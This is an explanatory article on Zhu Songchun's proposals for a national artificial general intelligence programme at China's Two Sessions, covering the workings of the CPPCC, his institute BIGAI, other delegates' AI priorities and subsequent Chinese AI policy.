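# Zhu Songchun's proposals on artificial general intelligence at China's Two Sessions

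## Who Zhu Songchun is and what a CPPCC member can do

Zhu Songchun is a Chinese computer scientist who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), a state-backed laboratory founded in 2020. It aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of tasks a person can. Since 2023 Zhu has sat on the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), which advises China's leadership, and he has used that seat to recommend policy on AGI.

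### The path of a proposal

The CPPCC cannot make law. It was China's main legislative body just after the Communist victory in the civil war, but the National People's Congress (NPC) later took over that function (Wiebrecht 2024, *Expertise and Responsiveness in People's Political Consultative Conferences*). Consultative conferences now exist at national, provincial and local level. About 60% of their members do not belong to the Communist Party, but the party controls who gets in. Its United Front Work Department, which manages relations with people outside the party, leads the vetting of candidates. Among those who are politically acceptable, occupation weighs heavily, a pattern that a well-known AI scientist like Zhu fits.

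The National Committee meets each March in Beijing alongside the NPC, and the two meetings are called the Two Sessions. Nearly 3,000 NPC deputies and more than 2,100 CPPCC members took part in 2026, according to China Daily (2026). CPPCC members also attend the NPC's session and discuss the government's annual work report, but they cannot vote there.

A member's main tool is the proposal (提案), a written recommendation for the authorities to consider. A member can submit one alone, which makes it much easier to put forward than a bill in the NPC, where a deputy generally needs 30 co-sponsors. Proposals can also come from several members jointly, from the CPPCC's special committees, from the parties and mass organisations that belong to the CPPCC, and from groups of members during the March session. Most proposals arrive then, though the CPPCC accepts them all year.

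The CPPCC's Proposals Committee then screens the submissions. According to its report on the 2026 session, published by People's Daily as *中国人民政治协商会议第十四届全国委员会提案委员会关于政协十四届四次会议提案审查情况的报告* (2026), it had received 5,865 submissions by the evening of 5 March. The committee formally filed 5,005 of them, merged 451 with others, and downgraded 409 to "opinions and suggestions", so about one in seven did not become a separate proposal.

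After the session, each filed proposal goes to the body responsible for its subject, usually a ministry. In the 2020 cycle, ministries under the State Council, China's cabinet, took the lead on 4,115 CPPCC proposals, or 84.9% of the total, according to *"Suggestions" and "Proposals" from Two Sessions* (2021) in Pekingnology, a personal newsletter by an employee of the state news agency Xinhua. A proposal on AGI research would most naturally go to the Ministry of Science and Technology, and one on training students to the Ministry of Education. According to Wiebrecht, the responsible department has five months to answer. The member then fills in a feedback form, and the result counts in the performance reviews of the officials who wrote the answer.

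The department must reply to a proposal, but it need not do what the member asked. CGTN's *99.9% handled* (2025), an explainer from the state broadcaster, says that every proposal gets a reply, whether or not it is adopted. The 99.9% in its title is therefore the share of proposals handled, and it doesn't show how much advice the government took. CPPCC leaders reported the same rate in March 2025 and again in March 2026. A more useful figure is the number of proposals the CPPCC picked out as "key" ones whose handling it would supervise, which was 76 of the 5,061 filed in the 2025 cycle.

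Replies vary a good deal in substance. Pekingnology translated one in which the National Health Commission refused to let single women freeze their eggs to delay childbirth, and gave its medical and ethical reasons at length. In another, the securities regulator agreed with a proposal to tighten company law on self-dealing by controlling shareholders and promised to work with the legislature on the change, which had yet to be made.

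The best evidence on which suggestions get a favourable answer comes from the province of Hainan, where Wiebrecht analysed more than 9,000 suggestions that members submitted between 2005 and 2019, together with the government's responses. Departments were more likely to commit to action when a suggestion showed knowledge of the law, offered evidence and went into some complexity, and technical departments were especially receptive. Leaders of the consultative conference did better than ordinary members, but party members and officials had no general advantage. If Beijing works the same way, a specialist like Zhu has a real chance of a sympathetic hearing. It may well not, since Hainan is one small province, and the study measured what departments said they would do, not what they did.

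### What outsiders can know

Nobody publishes the full set of proposals. The CPPCC released about 2,000 excerpts in the 2025 cycle, and some members publish their own texts. Many ministries post their replies to proposals online, and the National Health Commission alone had posted more than 400 answers to NPC deputies by early 2021, so Wiebrecht's claim that government replies at the national level are not accessible is too strong. The ministries' pages don't include the proposals themselves. The replies quote or paraphrase fragments of them, and sometimes leave out the name of the person who wrote the proposal.

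Yu notes in *Two Sessions on AI*, a review of the March 2024 meetings, that outsiders depend mostly on the Chinese press for information on AI policy. In the best-known case, the roundup *AI proposals at Two Sessions* reports that in March 2023 Zhu suggested "in a proposal" that China treat AGI as a modern counterpart of its nuclear and satellite programme. This is decent evidence that Zhu advocated the idea publicly and presented it as a formal proposal. The roundup does not give the full wording or show whether the Proposals Committee filed the document or merged it with another, which ministry answered, or what the answer was.

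Press reports also mix formal proposals with comments from interviews, which members give in the corridors of the Two Sessions and at conferences months away from any session. Zhu gave his most detailed recent account of his views in a January 2025 interview with a state-run financial outlet, around a forum at Peking University. He did not submit that account to the state, and no ministry had to answer it.

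Influence is harder still to establish. If a member recommends a policy in March and the government announces it in June, the member may have persuaded someone. But the government may also have been planning the policy before the member proposed it. According to an account of the CPPCC's work printed in People's Daily in March 2026, the body briefs its members on official concerns and circulates suggested topics for proposals. A press report of the proposal is not enough to tell which happened.

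### Zhu and his institute

Zhu made his name in computer vision, the study of how machines can interpret images. He took his doctorate at Harvard and worked at Brown, Stanford and then the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), spending 28 years in the United States in all. His research there, according to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, shaped his views on why AGI is needed and how to build it. (CSET is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American policy institute that follows Chinese AI closely.)

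He returned to China in September 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). He also became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and of its School of Intelligence Science, and the press still gave him both titles in January 2025. *迈向通用人工智能* ("Toward AGI"), a BIGAI brochure that covers events up to March 2026, now lists him as BIGAI's director, a chair professor at both Peking and Tsinghua universities, and a CPPCC member.

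BIGAI is a non-profit research body. The Beijing city government sponsored its creation, and the national ministries of science and education support it. CSET described it as the only Chinese laboratory to openly embrace AGI as its sole mission, and said it had premises for a staff of 1,000 and had recruited some 30 leading scientists from American and British research universities. BIGAI and Peking University run a national key laboratory, which the Ministry of Science and Technology approved in 2023. The institute also trains undergraduates through special AGI classes at Peking and Tsinghua, and doctoral students through a joint programme with leading universities, supported by the Ministry of Education. Its brochure also presents a group of companies in robotics, chips and computing, one of which has raised more than a billion yuan.

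Zhu therefore has an institutional interest in the policies he recommends. If China spent more on AGI research and training, BIGAI would be an obvious candidate for some of the money. This is normal for CPPCC members, who are chosen for their occupations and mostly write about what they know. Pekingnology could not determine whether any conflict-of-interest rules apply to their proposals or to the similar suggestions that NPC deputies make. It cites the chairman of a pig-farming company who, as an NPC deputy, publicly promoted his suggestion of special financing for large livestock farms.

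### What Zhu means by AGI

The slogan of Zhu's scientific programme is "small data, big task". He set out the programme in 2017, contrasting it with "big data, small task", his term for training a separate neural network for each narrow job on many labelled examples.

Zhu wants machines that learn as a toddler does, using built-in common sense about the physical world and about people to make up for a shortage of data. An engineer following the older practice collects many thousands of labelled photographs of cups to build a program that can only recognise cups. A toddler who has handled three or four cups knows that they hold water, that they spill when tipped, and that a bowl can be used instead. She can use what she has learned to drink, to pour, or to bring her grandfather a drink when he looks thirsty.

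BIGAI's design for such a machine has two parts, which the institute labels U and V. U represents the state of the world and the rules by which objects and societies behave. V represents the machine's own values as a function that scores how desirable different outcomes are. V is supposed to drive U, with the machine comparing the world as it is to the world it would prefer and deriving its tasks from the difference.

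Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its successors, fit badly into Zhu's original contrast because they train on vast amounts of text, yet a single model handles many tasks. CSET reported that Zhu rejected them as methodologically misguided and economically infeasible. The economic objection has not held up, since companies have gone on to train and sell such models on a huge scale. By January 2025 his public position was milder. In the interview with Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*, he objected to the belief that computing power alone is decisive and argued that there is more than one path to general intelligence.

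In the same interview, Zhu gave three marks of a general intelligence. It can complete an unlimited range of tasks, whereas earlier systems had a fixed list. It finds tasks for itself in any situation, which Zhu described with an everyday Chinese phrase about having an eye for what needs doing. And it makes decisions from its own values rather than being passively driven by data. BIGAI has built a rating scheme, the Tong Test, around these marks.

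This definition differs from the usual one and is more demanding. Many researchers would count a system as AGI if it could do any job a person can, even if it acted only when asked. Zhu's criteria also require the system to find its own tasks and act on its own values. The AGI he urges the state to pursue is therefore an autonomous agent.

通用人工智能 can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and CSET used the second in its translation of the January 2025 interview. According to a translator's note, Chinese writers who use the term usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. That may be generally true, but Zhu seems to be an exception. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence gives "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" as the English equivalent in its brochure and worked the letters A, G and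 I into its logo. "AGI" is the fair translation when Zhu is speaking. When the term appears in a government plan or another delegate's remarks, it may refer only to versatile models that many industries can use, so the shared wording does not establish that the state has adopted Zhu's goal.

### Two Bombs, One Satellite

Zhu's favourite comparison for an AGI effort is "Two Bombs, One Satellite" (两弹一星), the state programme that gave China nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and a satellite. The "two bombs" are the nuclear bomb and the missile, since the Chinese word 弹 covers both. In 1955 China's leaders decided to build nuclear weapons, and the following year they set up a missile research academy. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched its first satellite in April 1970.

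The programme was as much a way of organising people as a weapons project. From late 1962 a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai directed the nuclear work, and later the missile and satellite work. It could call on ministries, the army, factories and research institutes across the country, and it moved scientists and scarce funds to where they were needed. Several leading scientists had trained abroad, including Qian Xuesen, who returned from California in 1955 and led the missile work.

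According to CSET, Zhu told high-level state bodies that his AGI project was as important as the older programme. One can accept that and still doubt that a central commission is the right way to run AI research. BIGAI does lean towards central organisation, though. Its brochure describes its model as a "new whole-nation system", the official phrase for concentrating the country's resources on a strategic goal. Under this model, university professors do the original research, the institute assembles the results into working systems, and joint laboratories with companies put them to use.

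The weapons scientists could tell whether they had succeeded, because they could see whether a bomb exploded and hear a satellite in orbit on the radio. An AGI programme would lack such a clear test, since researchers do not agree on what would show that a machine has general intelligence. A commission in charge of building such a machine would first have to decide what counted as success.

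## Zhu's case for a national AGI programme

Zhu put his case to the state about three months after ChatGPT's release. The CPPCC National Committee he had just joined opened its first session on 4 March 2023. His proposal to raise AGI to the rank of Two Bombs, One Satellite is known from a Chinese press account translated in *AI proposals at Two Sessions*. It is his only publicly documented formal proposal on AGI. He made his later statements on the subject in interviews and speeches.

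### The proposal of March 2023

Zhu started from a change of mood. Six months earlier, he said, many Chinese experts had thought AGI unreachable, and then ChatGPT made the public feel that it was close. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI will be the high ground of international competition in science and technology for the next ten to twenty years.
2. It will disrupt many fields at once, including the military, industry, social governance and "cognitive confrontation", meaning the contest to shape what people believe and how they decide.
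3. The first country to build a truly general intelligent agent will hold the "ace in the hole" in that competition.
4. The United States is ahead, and the gap may keep widening.
5. The state should therefore plan clusters for AGI research, industry and investment funds, covering the whole chain and under domestic control.

The breadth of the effects is the best reason to involve the state. If a technology changes one industry, the companies in that industry have good reason to pay for it. If it also changes armed forces and public administration, no company would receive all the benefits or suffer all the harm of coming second, so companies alone would probably invest too little. Zhu later told 晓静 (2026), in *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*, an interview for Tencent Tech, that the plan included funds because investors want projects they can package and exit quickly, and original research that needs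 five or ten years struggles to find support.

The claim about the "ace in the hole" is much weaker. The press account gives no reason why coming first would be decisive and not just useful. Zhu compared AGI's influence to that of an atomic bomb in information technology. The United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949, but China still got a deterrent despite following nineteen years behind the Americans. That history supports the view that China needs AGI, but not that it must get there first. One could answer that AGI is different because it would speed up research on its own successors, so that a small lead would grow, but the account does not report Zhu making that argument.

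The press account cites "public reports" that Microsoft had invested more than $3 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as of 2022 and would invest another $10 billion over the next few years. It cites an unnamed "credible public document" for the claim that the United States had put more than $2 billion into university laboratories working on AGI. The reporter may have taken these figures from Zhu's proposal or added them as background. The university total depends on which grants one counts as AGI research. The account gives no Chinese figure for comparison, so the figures show that Americans were spending heavily but not how large the gap with China was.

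These figures are also in tension with Zhu's own view of the technology. Microsoft was paying for large language models, and Zhu told 晓静 that he had said since the start of the ChatGPT boom that such models would not naturally lead to AGI. If he is right, it is unclear why China should worry about its rival spending on the wrong method. Zhu offered an answer in the same interview, three years after the proposal. He said that even if the American boom turns out to be a bubble, the United States will have gained data centres, power supply, chips, talent and tax revenue.

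Domestic control needs a separate justification, since a country can often buy what it does not make. A good example came later, in June 2026, when the US government, citing national security, required the American company Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its most advanced models. In the published text of a speech he gave that July, Zhu said this had broken the expectation that other countries could rely on access to American AI. This is a fair point, but it supports having capable Chinese models of any kind, including the large language models he criticises.

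Zhu held much of this view well before ChatGPT. In spring 2021, Peking University's article *最强联合PLUS！北大清华通用人工智能实验班开启！* reported him saying that AGI would be the focus of international AI competition for the next 10 to 20 years and a main battlefield for China. He gave almost the same period in 2023. Both times he was describing how long the competition would matter, not predicting when AGI would arrive. In 2021, though, he was mainly asking for people.

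### Talent as the key to the race

Zhu returned to the subject of talent at the 2024 Two Sessions. On 10 March, at the "Members' Corridor", a group press interview on the sidelines, he called AGI the high ground of global technological competition and said that to win it, "the key lies in nurturing the talent", as quoted in Global Times' *China to chart AI exploration path aligned with national reality* (2024). He also called AGI typical of "new quality productive forces", the leadership's phrase for growth driven by advanced technology. *What CPPCC members say* (Ma, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), in China Daily, carried a shorter version of his remarks, in which he hoped for a technological path suited to China's national conditions.

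Zhu made these remarks to journalists, and the reports contain no request for a particular sum, number of students or change of rules. He mostly described what China was already doing. CGTN reported that he cited the AGI classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities and a joint training programme that eight other universities had entered with BIGAI the year before.

Zhu also presented Tongtong, BIGAI's AGI "child". Global Times called it a humanoid robot. Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong'* (2024) describes it as a "digital person", which fits better, since BIGAI built a simulated environment for its tasks. Zhu said it would in future pour tea, keep people company, help with housework and care for the elderly. He argued more broadly that ordinary household abilities contain the core technical problems of AGI. To help someone who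 is busy, a machine has to work out what the person wants and act without an instruction.

Zhu told reporters that Tongtong had "the complete neural and value system" of a child of three or four. Nobody has reproduced a child's nervous system in software, so his claim is best read loosely, as meaning that Tongtong performed like a child of that age on some tasks. In its brochure, BIGAI now rates Tongtong at the level of a child of five or six. 晓静 writes that this rating is based on the team's own way of measuring and covers only some cognitive and behavioural abilities.

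### How the training schemes work

Zhu's case for new courses rested partly on his experience in the United States, where he had admitted many students from Peking and Tsinghua universities and read their transcripts. In the 2021 article, he said Chinese universities treated AI as an area of application and gave it only about 10 to 15% of the curriculum, often concentrated on fashionable topics. He said companies offered enormous salaries but still couldn't find the right people. He argued that China would find it very hard to build a research force by recruiting from abroad alone, so it had to train its own top students.

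He began preparing the Peking class when he took up his post there in October 2020. The university held a recruitment talk that December for students of Yuanpei College, its interdisciplinary undergraduate college, and had chosen 26 of them by late January 2021. Teaching started that spring. Tsinghua's class is in the Department of Automation, which began recruiting for 30 places in April 2021. Students apply in the second semester of their first year, and those from other departments can apply if they transfer.

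Peking University's curriculum combines selected courses in mathematics, physics and computing with material written for the class. The university planned seven core AI courses, four courses that combine AI with the humanities, social sciences and arts, three practical courses, and advanced electives shared with graduate students. The core courses cover vision, language, cognition, robotics, machine learning and multi-agent systems. Zhu argued that AI research had split into these fields decades earlier and was now coming together again, so a student who knew only one could not build a general system. Students also do research on BIGAI's platforms. They receive a degree in artificial intelligence, while the Tsinghua students receive one in engineering.

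In the joint doctoral training plan, which began in 2023, each student has one supervisor at a university and another at BIGAI. The universities and BIGAI tie admissions to particular research platforms, supervisors and projects. Students can propose a topic that builds on BIGAI's research or join a project BIGAI has announced. The brochure says the plan puts students' interests first, but also that their research should help overcome the bottlenecks of AI's current "big data" paradigm.

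The plan trains people in Zhu's own approach as well as in AI generally. A reasonable defence is that, if most Chinese laboratories and companies are working on large language models, a separate school adds variety and better protects the country if that method stalls. The risk is that a doctoral student who comes to doubt "small data, big task" depends on a supervisor and a project committed to it. A national programme on this pattern would need several such schools to spread the state's risk.

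There is little evidence of results. The two first classes had 56 places in total, few compared with the large numbers of people Zhu said China needed. For the doctoral plan, the brochure names students at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of Science and Technology of China, but gives no total and does not report where graduates go. It celebrates two undergraduates whom Peking University named among its ten students of the year, from a student body of more than 40,000. One belonged to the first AGI class, and the other was an intern at BIGAI from a different school. Both were presumably exceptional students when they arrived, so the awards are weak evidence of the quality of the teaching.

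### The interview of January 2025

On 11 January 2025 Zhu gave a keynote at Peking University's Guanghua New Year Forum, where Yuan also interviewed him. He was now arguing less about how much China should invest and more about whose ideas should guide it.

Zhu said that there had long been a "U.S.-dominated narrative" in science and technology. In AI, this narrative presents data, computing power and chips as barriers that other countries cannot cross. He argued that people and companies elsewhere who accept this narrative lose confidence, invest cautiously and innovate more slowly. International capital then flows to the United States and pays for more research there, which widens the technological gap.

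Some of this is plausible, because investment depends on what people expect. But capital also goes to American companies because they have strong products and large revenues, and American restrictions on chip exports are an obstacle whatever people believe. Zhu offered no evidence to separate the effect of the story from that of the advantages it describes. He was more careful in July 2026, when he told 晓静 that chips were certainly important and that China had to develop its own hardware and software. He complained that people blamed everything on a shortage of chips, while computing centres without the right architecture or real users could waste the money spent on them.

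Instead of imitation, Zhu recommended a maxim associated with Mao Zedong's military strategy, 你打你的、我打我的, roughly "you fight your way and I'll fight mine". He also said that China should be "playing Go", a game in which a player wins by controlling more of the board and can give up a local fight to do so. For research, this seems to mean that a Chinese laboratory need not match every American model as it appears. Zhu cited the "Battle of the Hundred Models" of 2023, when Chinese companies rushed out similar language models, as an example of the opposite approach. He thought it had wasted resources without producing a core breakthrough.

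Zhu told Yuan that China urgently needed to change how it evaluates and rewards research, but he named no specific measure in the interview. His later remarks give a better idea of what he wanted. He divides innovation in AGI into five levels (philosophy, mathematical framework, model, algorithm and execution) and says that most of the industry's work happens at the last two. Guangming Online's *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯* (2026) reports his complaint that China publishes a great many papers but mostly makes small improvements within Western frameworks. A reform in this spirit would presumably reward years spent developing a new theory more than a steady supply of papers. Assessors would also need a way to tell an original theory from an unproductive one, which is hard early on. Their assessments would cover BIGAI, which has an unorthodox programme.

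Zhu told Yuan that China should explain to the public that AGI is a large scientific and social project, direct research towards agents driven by values, and organise strong teams that can escape wasteful internal competition. He also wanted the state to use large simulations of society to improve how it governs. BIGAI's simulator models individuals, organisations and whole societies, using real urban districts and anonymised data on a population in the millions. According to Guangming Online, it is already in use in a high-tech district of Wuhan, and its applications include traffic, risk warnings and policy assessment. The simulator is the most concrete example of "social governance", which Zhu listed in 2023 among the fields AGI would disrupt.

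In describing China's strengths, Zhu said that its large population and many uses for AI provide massive data for training models. This fits awkwardly with the rest of his case, because such data mainly helps the data-intensive method he wants China to rely on less.

Nine days after the forum, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. R1 supported Zhu's claim that a Chinese laboratory could compete without matching American spending on computing. But R1 was a large language model, and DeepSeek had built it by improving the method that Zhu thought China should look beyond.

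### What is on record since 2023

Zhu appears to have no formal proposals on the public record for 2024, 2025 or 2026, on AGI or anything else, though he may well have submitted some that never became public. The documented material consists of his remarks at the Members' Corridor in 2024, and interviews and speeches he gave outside the Two Sessions in the following two years.

The fullest of these is the speech of 19 July 2026 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, an annual industry event he had last attended in 2019. He reminded the audience of his January 2025 speech and said that the recent turmoil in technology shares had confirmed it. He also sharpened his argument about independence, saying that China's real constraint lies above the neck, in thought and understanding, rather than in the American controls that people often say have the country by the neck.

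Falling share prices are poor evidence for this. They reflect what investors expect companies to earn, and Zhu told 晓静 that the commercial value of language models and their ability to lead to AGI are separate questions. 晓静 notes that the leading American companies were still increasing their investment in large models, and that Chinese companies generally regarded these models as the most efficient tool available, even if they were not the end point. Tongtong had not yet proved commercially viable.

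Zhu's definition of AGI means that much of this does not count against his technical claim. In July 2026 he still required a system to set its own tasks and act on its own values, so a language model that writes software or proves theorems on request does not qualify, however good it becomes. But in the 2023 proposal, Zhu justified a national programme by AGI's effects on armies, industry and government. If language models can produce many of those effects without meeting his definition, the state has a strong reason to fund AI but a weaker one to fund his kind of AGI in particular.

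Zhu's latest public remarks show how useful AI can be without AGI. In October 2026 he hosted an episode of a People's Daily programme on AI Plus, the government's policy of applying AI across the economy. He appeared as a CPPCC member, but his remarks were not a proposal. People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) reports that he called for "steady steps in independent development" and praised a community in Chongqing where an AI assistant answers residents' requests around the clock. The programme also featured an asphalt factory in Shandong, where an AI model that tunes production had cut manual control-room operations by more than 80%.

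## Other delegates' priorities and what the government did

Most delegates who spoke about AI at the Two Sessions had more immediate priorities than AGI. A few had supported a national AGI effort in March 2023, but Yu found that a year later only a handful mentioned AGI research and most thought AGI remote from China's economic needs. Yu named Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the voice-recognition company iFlytek, as the exception. Yu missed at least one other, since Global Times reported Zhu's remarks on AGI from the same session.

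### Applications first

In 2023, Zhou Hongyi, a CPPCC member and the founder of the internet-security company Qihoo 360, proposed a Chinese counterpart to the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *AI proposals at Two Sessions*. A large technology company would team up with a leading research institute, and the state would support several open-source projects. His emphasis had shifted by March 2024, when he told a business news outlet that China needed more time to catch up in foundation models, the large general models on which developers build products, but could already compete in specialised applications.

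He also submitted a formal recommendation that year. It asked government bodies and state-owned companies to open up their own operations as places to use AI. Other companies would first put their internal knowledge in order and then adapt language models to particular jobs. (Zhou made a proposal on the safety of large models as well.)

Qian Feng, a CPPCC member and engineering academician, went further and called AI "merely a tool and means" for manufacturing. He wanted engineers to begin with a factory's problems, such as energy use or quality control, and then look for AI that could help. Yu quotes these remarks without saying whether Qian put them in a proposal.

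The argument for applications can hold even if AGI is possible. A company that has organised its data and retrained its staff can switch to a better model when one appears, so that work keeps its value. But the company needs a good model to switch to, and several other delegates doubted that China could count on having one.

### National models and pooled computing

Liu Qingfeng is an NPC deputy, so he submits recommendations to the legislature rather than CPPCC proposals. In 2023 he wanted a public computing platform open to research institutes and start-ups, a national data platform, and large models that run entirely on Chinese hardware and software. The next year he told an economic newspaper that AGI was a contest China must win. He also recommended state investment in algorithms, computing, data and open-source platforms, with special projects on the ethics of AGI.

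Liu and Zhu both wanted AGI, but they would have judged progress differently. For Liu, the "main battlefield" was repeated comparison with the best American language models. He estimated that iFlytek's model would match OpenAI's GPT-4 within six months, that GPT-5's release could widen the gap to more than a year, and that a well-organised effort might then close it in one to two years. Zhu would regard much of this competition as aimed at the wrong goal.

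In remarks to the press in 2024, Zhang Yunquan, a CPPCC member who researches supercomputing at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, recommended building "sovereign-level" foundation models with teams like those of Two Bombs, One Satellite, Zhu's favourite comparison. Sovereign-level models are ones that a country makes with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. Zhang complained that the Battle of the Hundred Models had scattered China's scarce computing power, and he wanted to pool the chips behind a few large models. Zhu later made a similar complaint about waste, but he wanted a different kind of research.

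A drawback of pooling resources is that officials must choose a team before anyone knows which one is best. In 2023, Kou Gang, a professor and CPPCC member, had suggested a looser arrangement. The state would connect existing computing centres into one network, let small companies and institutes pay for what they used, and support new companies so that a few incumbents could not dominate. The success of DeepSeek, a private company, with R1 ten months after Zhang spoke is also evidence against the need for a single national team. But it is only one case, and it doesn't show that China had enough chips.

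Other delegates focused on particular shortages. Cao Peng, of the online retailer JD.com, argued that Chinese chips would improve only if companies started using them widely. Zhou Yuan, who founded the question-and-answer site Zhihu, wanted common standards for labelling data and more access to public data. Like Zhu, these delegates tended to make proposals that suited their own organisations. For example, iFlytek was training a model on domestic chips, and JD.com was already running its services on them.

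By March 2026 Liu hoped that the new five-year plan would include specific arrangements for using AI in industry and turning research into products, as he told Hunan Daily (2026). This press comment does not show that he had given up on AGI.

Wang Jian, a CPPCC member who founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business, questioned the AI race itself. China Daily's *Chinese AI expert urges focus on global impact over AI rivalry* (2026) reports his view, given in an interview during that year's session, that what matters is which country contributes more to the world through AI. He thought China could contribute by publishing its models' weights, the learned numbers that let others run and adapt the models. He argued that this was more generous than publishing ordinary software because it also gives away the results of expensive computing and electricity.

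Wang's position is hard to reconcile with Zhu's 2023 argument that the first country to reach AGI would hold a decisive advantage. If Zhu is right, publishing the weights of an AGI system would give that advantage away. Wang's policy makes more sense if a country gains mainly from having many people build on its technology.

### Whether language models can get there

Zhu disagrees with Liu and Zhang on technical grounds. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that adding parameters to existing large models cannot achieve general AI. He compared China's progress with such models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. His reasons were that the models cannot be interpreted, may leak data, and lack a cognitive architecture (an organised set of mental functions), causal reasoning and mathematical reasoning.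 In a March 2025 feature, which BIGAI reposted as *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*, he said that the AI models popular at the time were no more truly intelligent than a "smart" phone.

Other Chinese scientists had doubts, but many were less categorical. Tang Jie, who founded the AI company Zhipu, thought larger models still had a lot of room to improve, though he believed human-level AI would also need experience of the physical world. Huang Tiejun, a former director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wanted to integrate language models with robotics and brain-inspired methods. Hannas and colleagues reviewed 63 research papers and identified 24 that addressed weaknesses in language models. Several of these are about adapting or fine-tuning the models, so they are better evidence that Chinese researchers wanted to improve the method than abandon it.

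Zhu's claim about mathematics has turned out to be wrong. A language model has since helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and it could not have done so without mathematical reasoning. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the American company Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. He found it with the company's language model Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

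METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, gave evidence on longer practical tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The time horizon was about one hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and METR estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

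Both results bear on the first of Zhu's three marks of general intelligence, the ability to complete an unlimited range of tasks. They make it much harder to argue that language models can solve only familiar, shallow problems. They do not show an unlimited range, because METR's tasks mostly involve software and neither result measures whether a machine can tidy a kitchen or care for someone who is ill.

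His second mark, finding tasks for oneself, remains mostly open. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge, who describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. METR's staff set the tasks they measured. A model that works for the equivalent of 27 hours must choose many intermediate steps, which is a modest form of finding its own tasks, but someone else supplied the goal. This evidence doesn't address the third mark, acting from one's own values, because a correct proof reveals very little about why a system made its choices.

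Zhu could also defend the exact words of his claim, which concerned adding parameters to the models of the time. Developers have since made the models larger, but they have also improved their training and given them tools. That defence supports his claim as worded but weakens his policy argument, because the improvements came from people who kept working on language models. His objections about opacity and data leakage are reasons for caution in using a system, but they do not limit what it can do, and on ability Liu's bet has held up better.

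### Government policy after the proposal

The government has done a good deal to spread existing AI through the economy and has funded research that might lead to AGI, but it has not made AGI a centrally directed national project in response to Zhu's proposals.

The first national signal came in late April 2023, about eight weeks after his proposal. After its quarterly economic meeting, the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group of 24 people, said China should attach importance to developing general AI, build an ecosystem for innovation and guard against risks. Jiang and Feng, of the South China Morning Post, reported that the term had never before appeared in a Politburo statement. One sentence of the statement covered general AI. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, it follows passages on electric vehicles, charging stations and the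 power grid.

The Politburo did not define the term. According to Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, the state-run Economic Daily later explained it as AI with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". Autonomy fits Zhu's idea of AGI quite well, but a newspaper's explanation is weak evidence of what the leaders meant.

Beijing's city government followed in May with detailed measures. It planned to subsidise and combine computing power through Alibaba's cloud unit and a local supercomputing centre, and it set up a data partnership with nine initial members. Four of the five items in the measures' technical section concern large language models. The fifth, on "new paths" to general AI, is the policy text closest to Zhu's own programme. It covers robots that learn in open environments, brain-inspired systems, a unified theory,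 and standards for testing.

The state also used competitions. In 2023 it invited organisations to bid for 52 research tasks in four "future industries", which China Electronics News lists as general AI, humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. Under the Two Bombs model, by contrast, a commission assigned the work.

In March 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced AI Plus. Later that month, at the China Development Forum, Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science, described research and application as separate lines of policy. He said the government would keep funding basic theory, while AI Plus would create large demonstrations of AI in use.

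President Xi Jinping combined the two approaches at a Politburo study session in April 2025. He wanted China to use its system for mobilising resources nationwide and to prioritise practical application, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025). National mobilisation therefore need not mean a single project aimed at AGI.

The State Council's AI Plus guidelines of August 2025 aimed to integrate AI broadly and deeply with every sector. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes their target as integrating AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. China could meet that target without building anything that Zhu would call AGI.

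The "AI plus manufacturing" plan of January 2026 was more specific and closely matched Qian Feng's priorities. By 2027 the government wanted three to five general-purpose large models deeply integrated into manufacturing, 100 high-quality industrial datasets and 500 typical applications to promote.

### AGI in the five-year plan

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy for 2026 to 2030, mentions AGI. The draft the government submitted in March 2026 included a commitment to explore development paths for AGI, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls this the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since the Politburo statement of 2023. The newsletter describes the wording as cautious because it gives no date and favours no single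 method. It also says the previous plan treated AI mainly as a research field, while this one focuses on putting AI to productive use.

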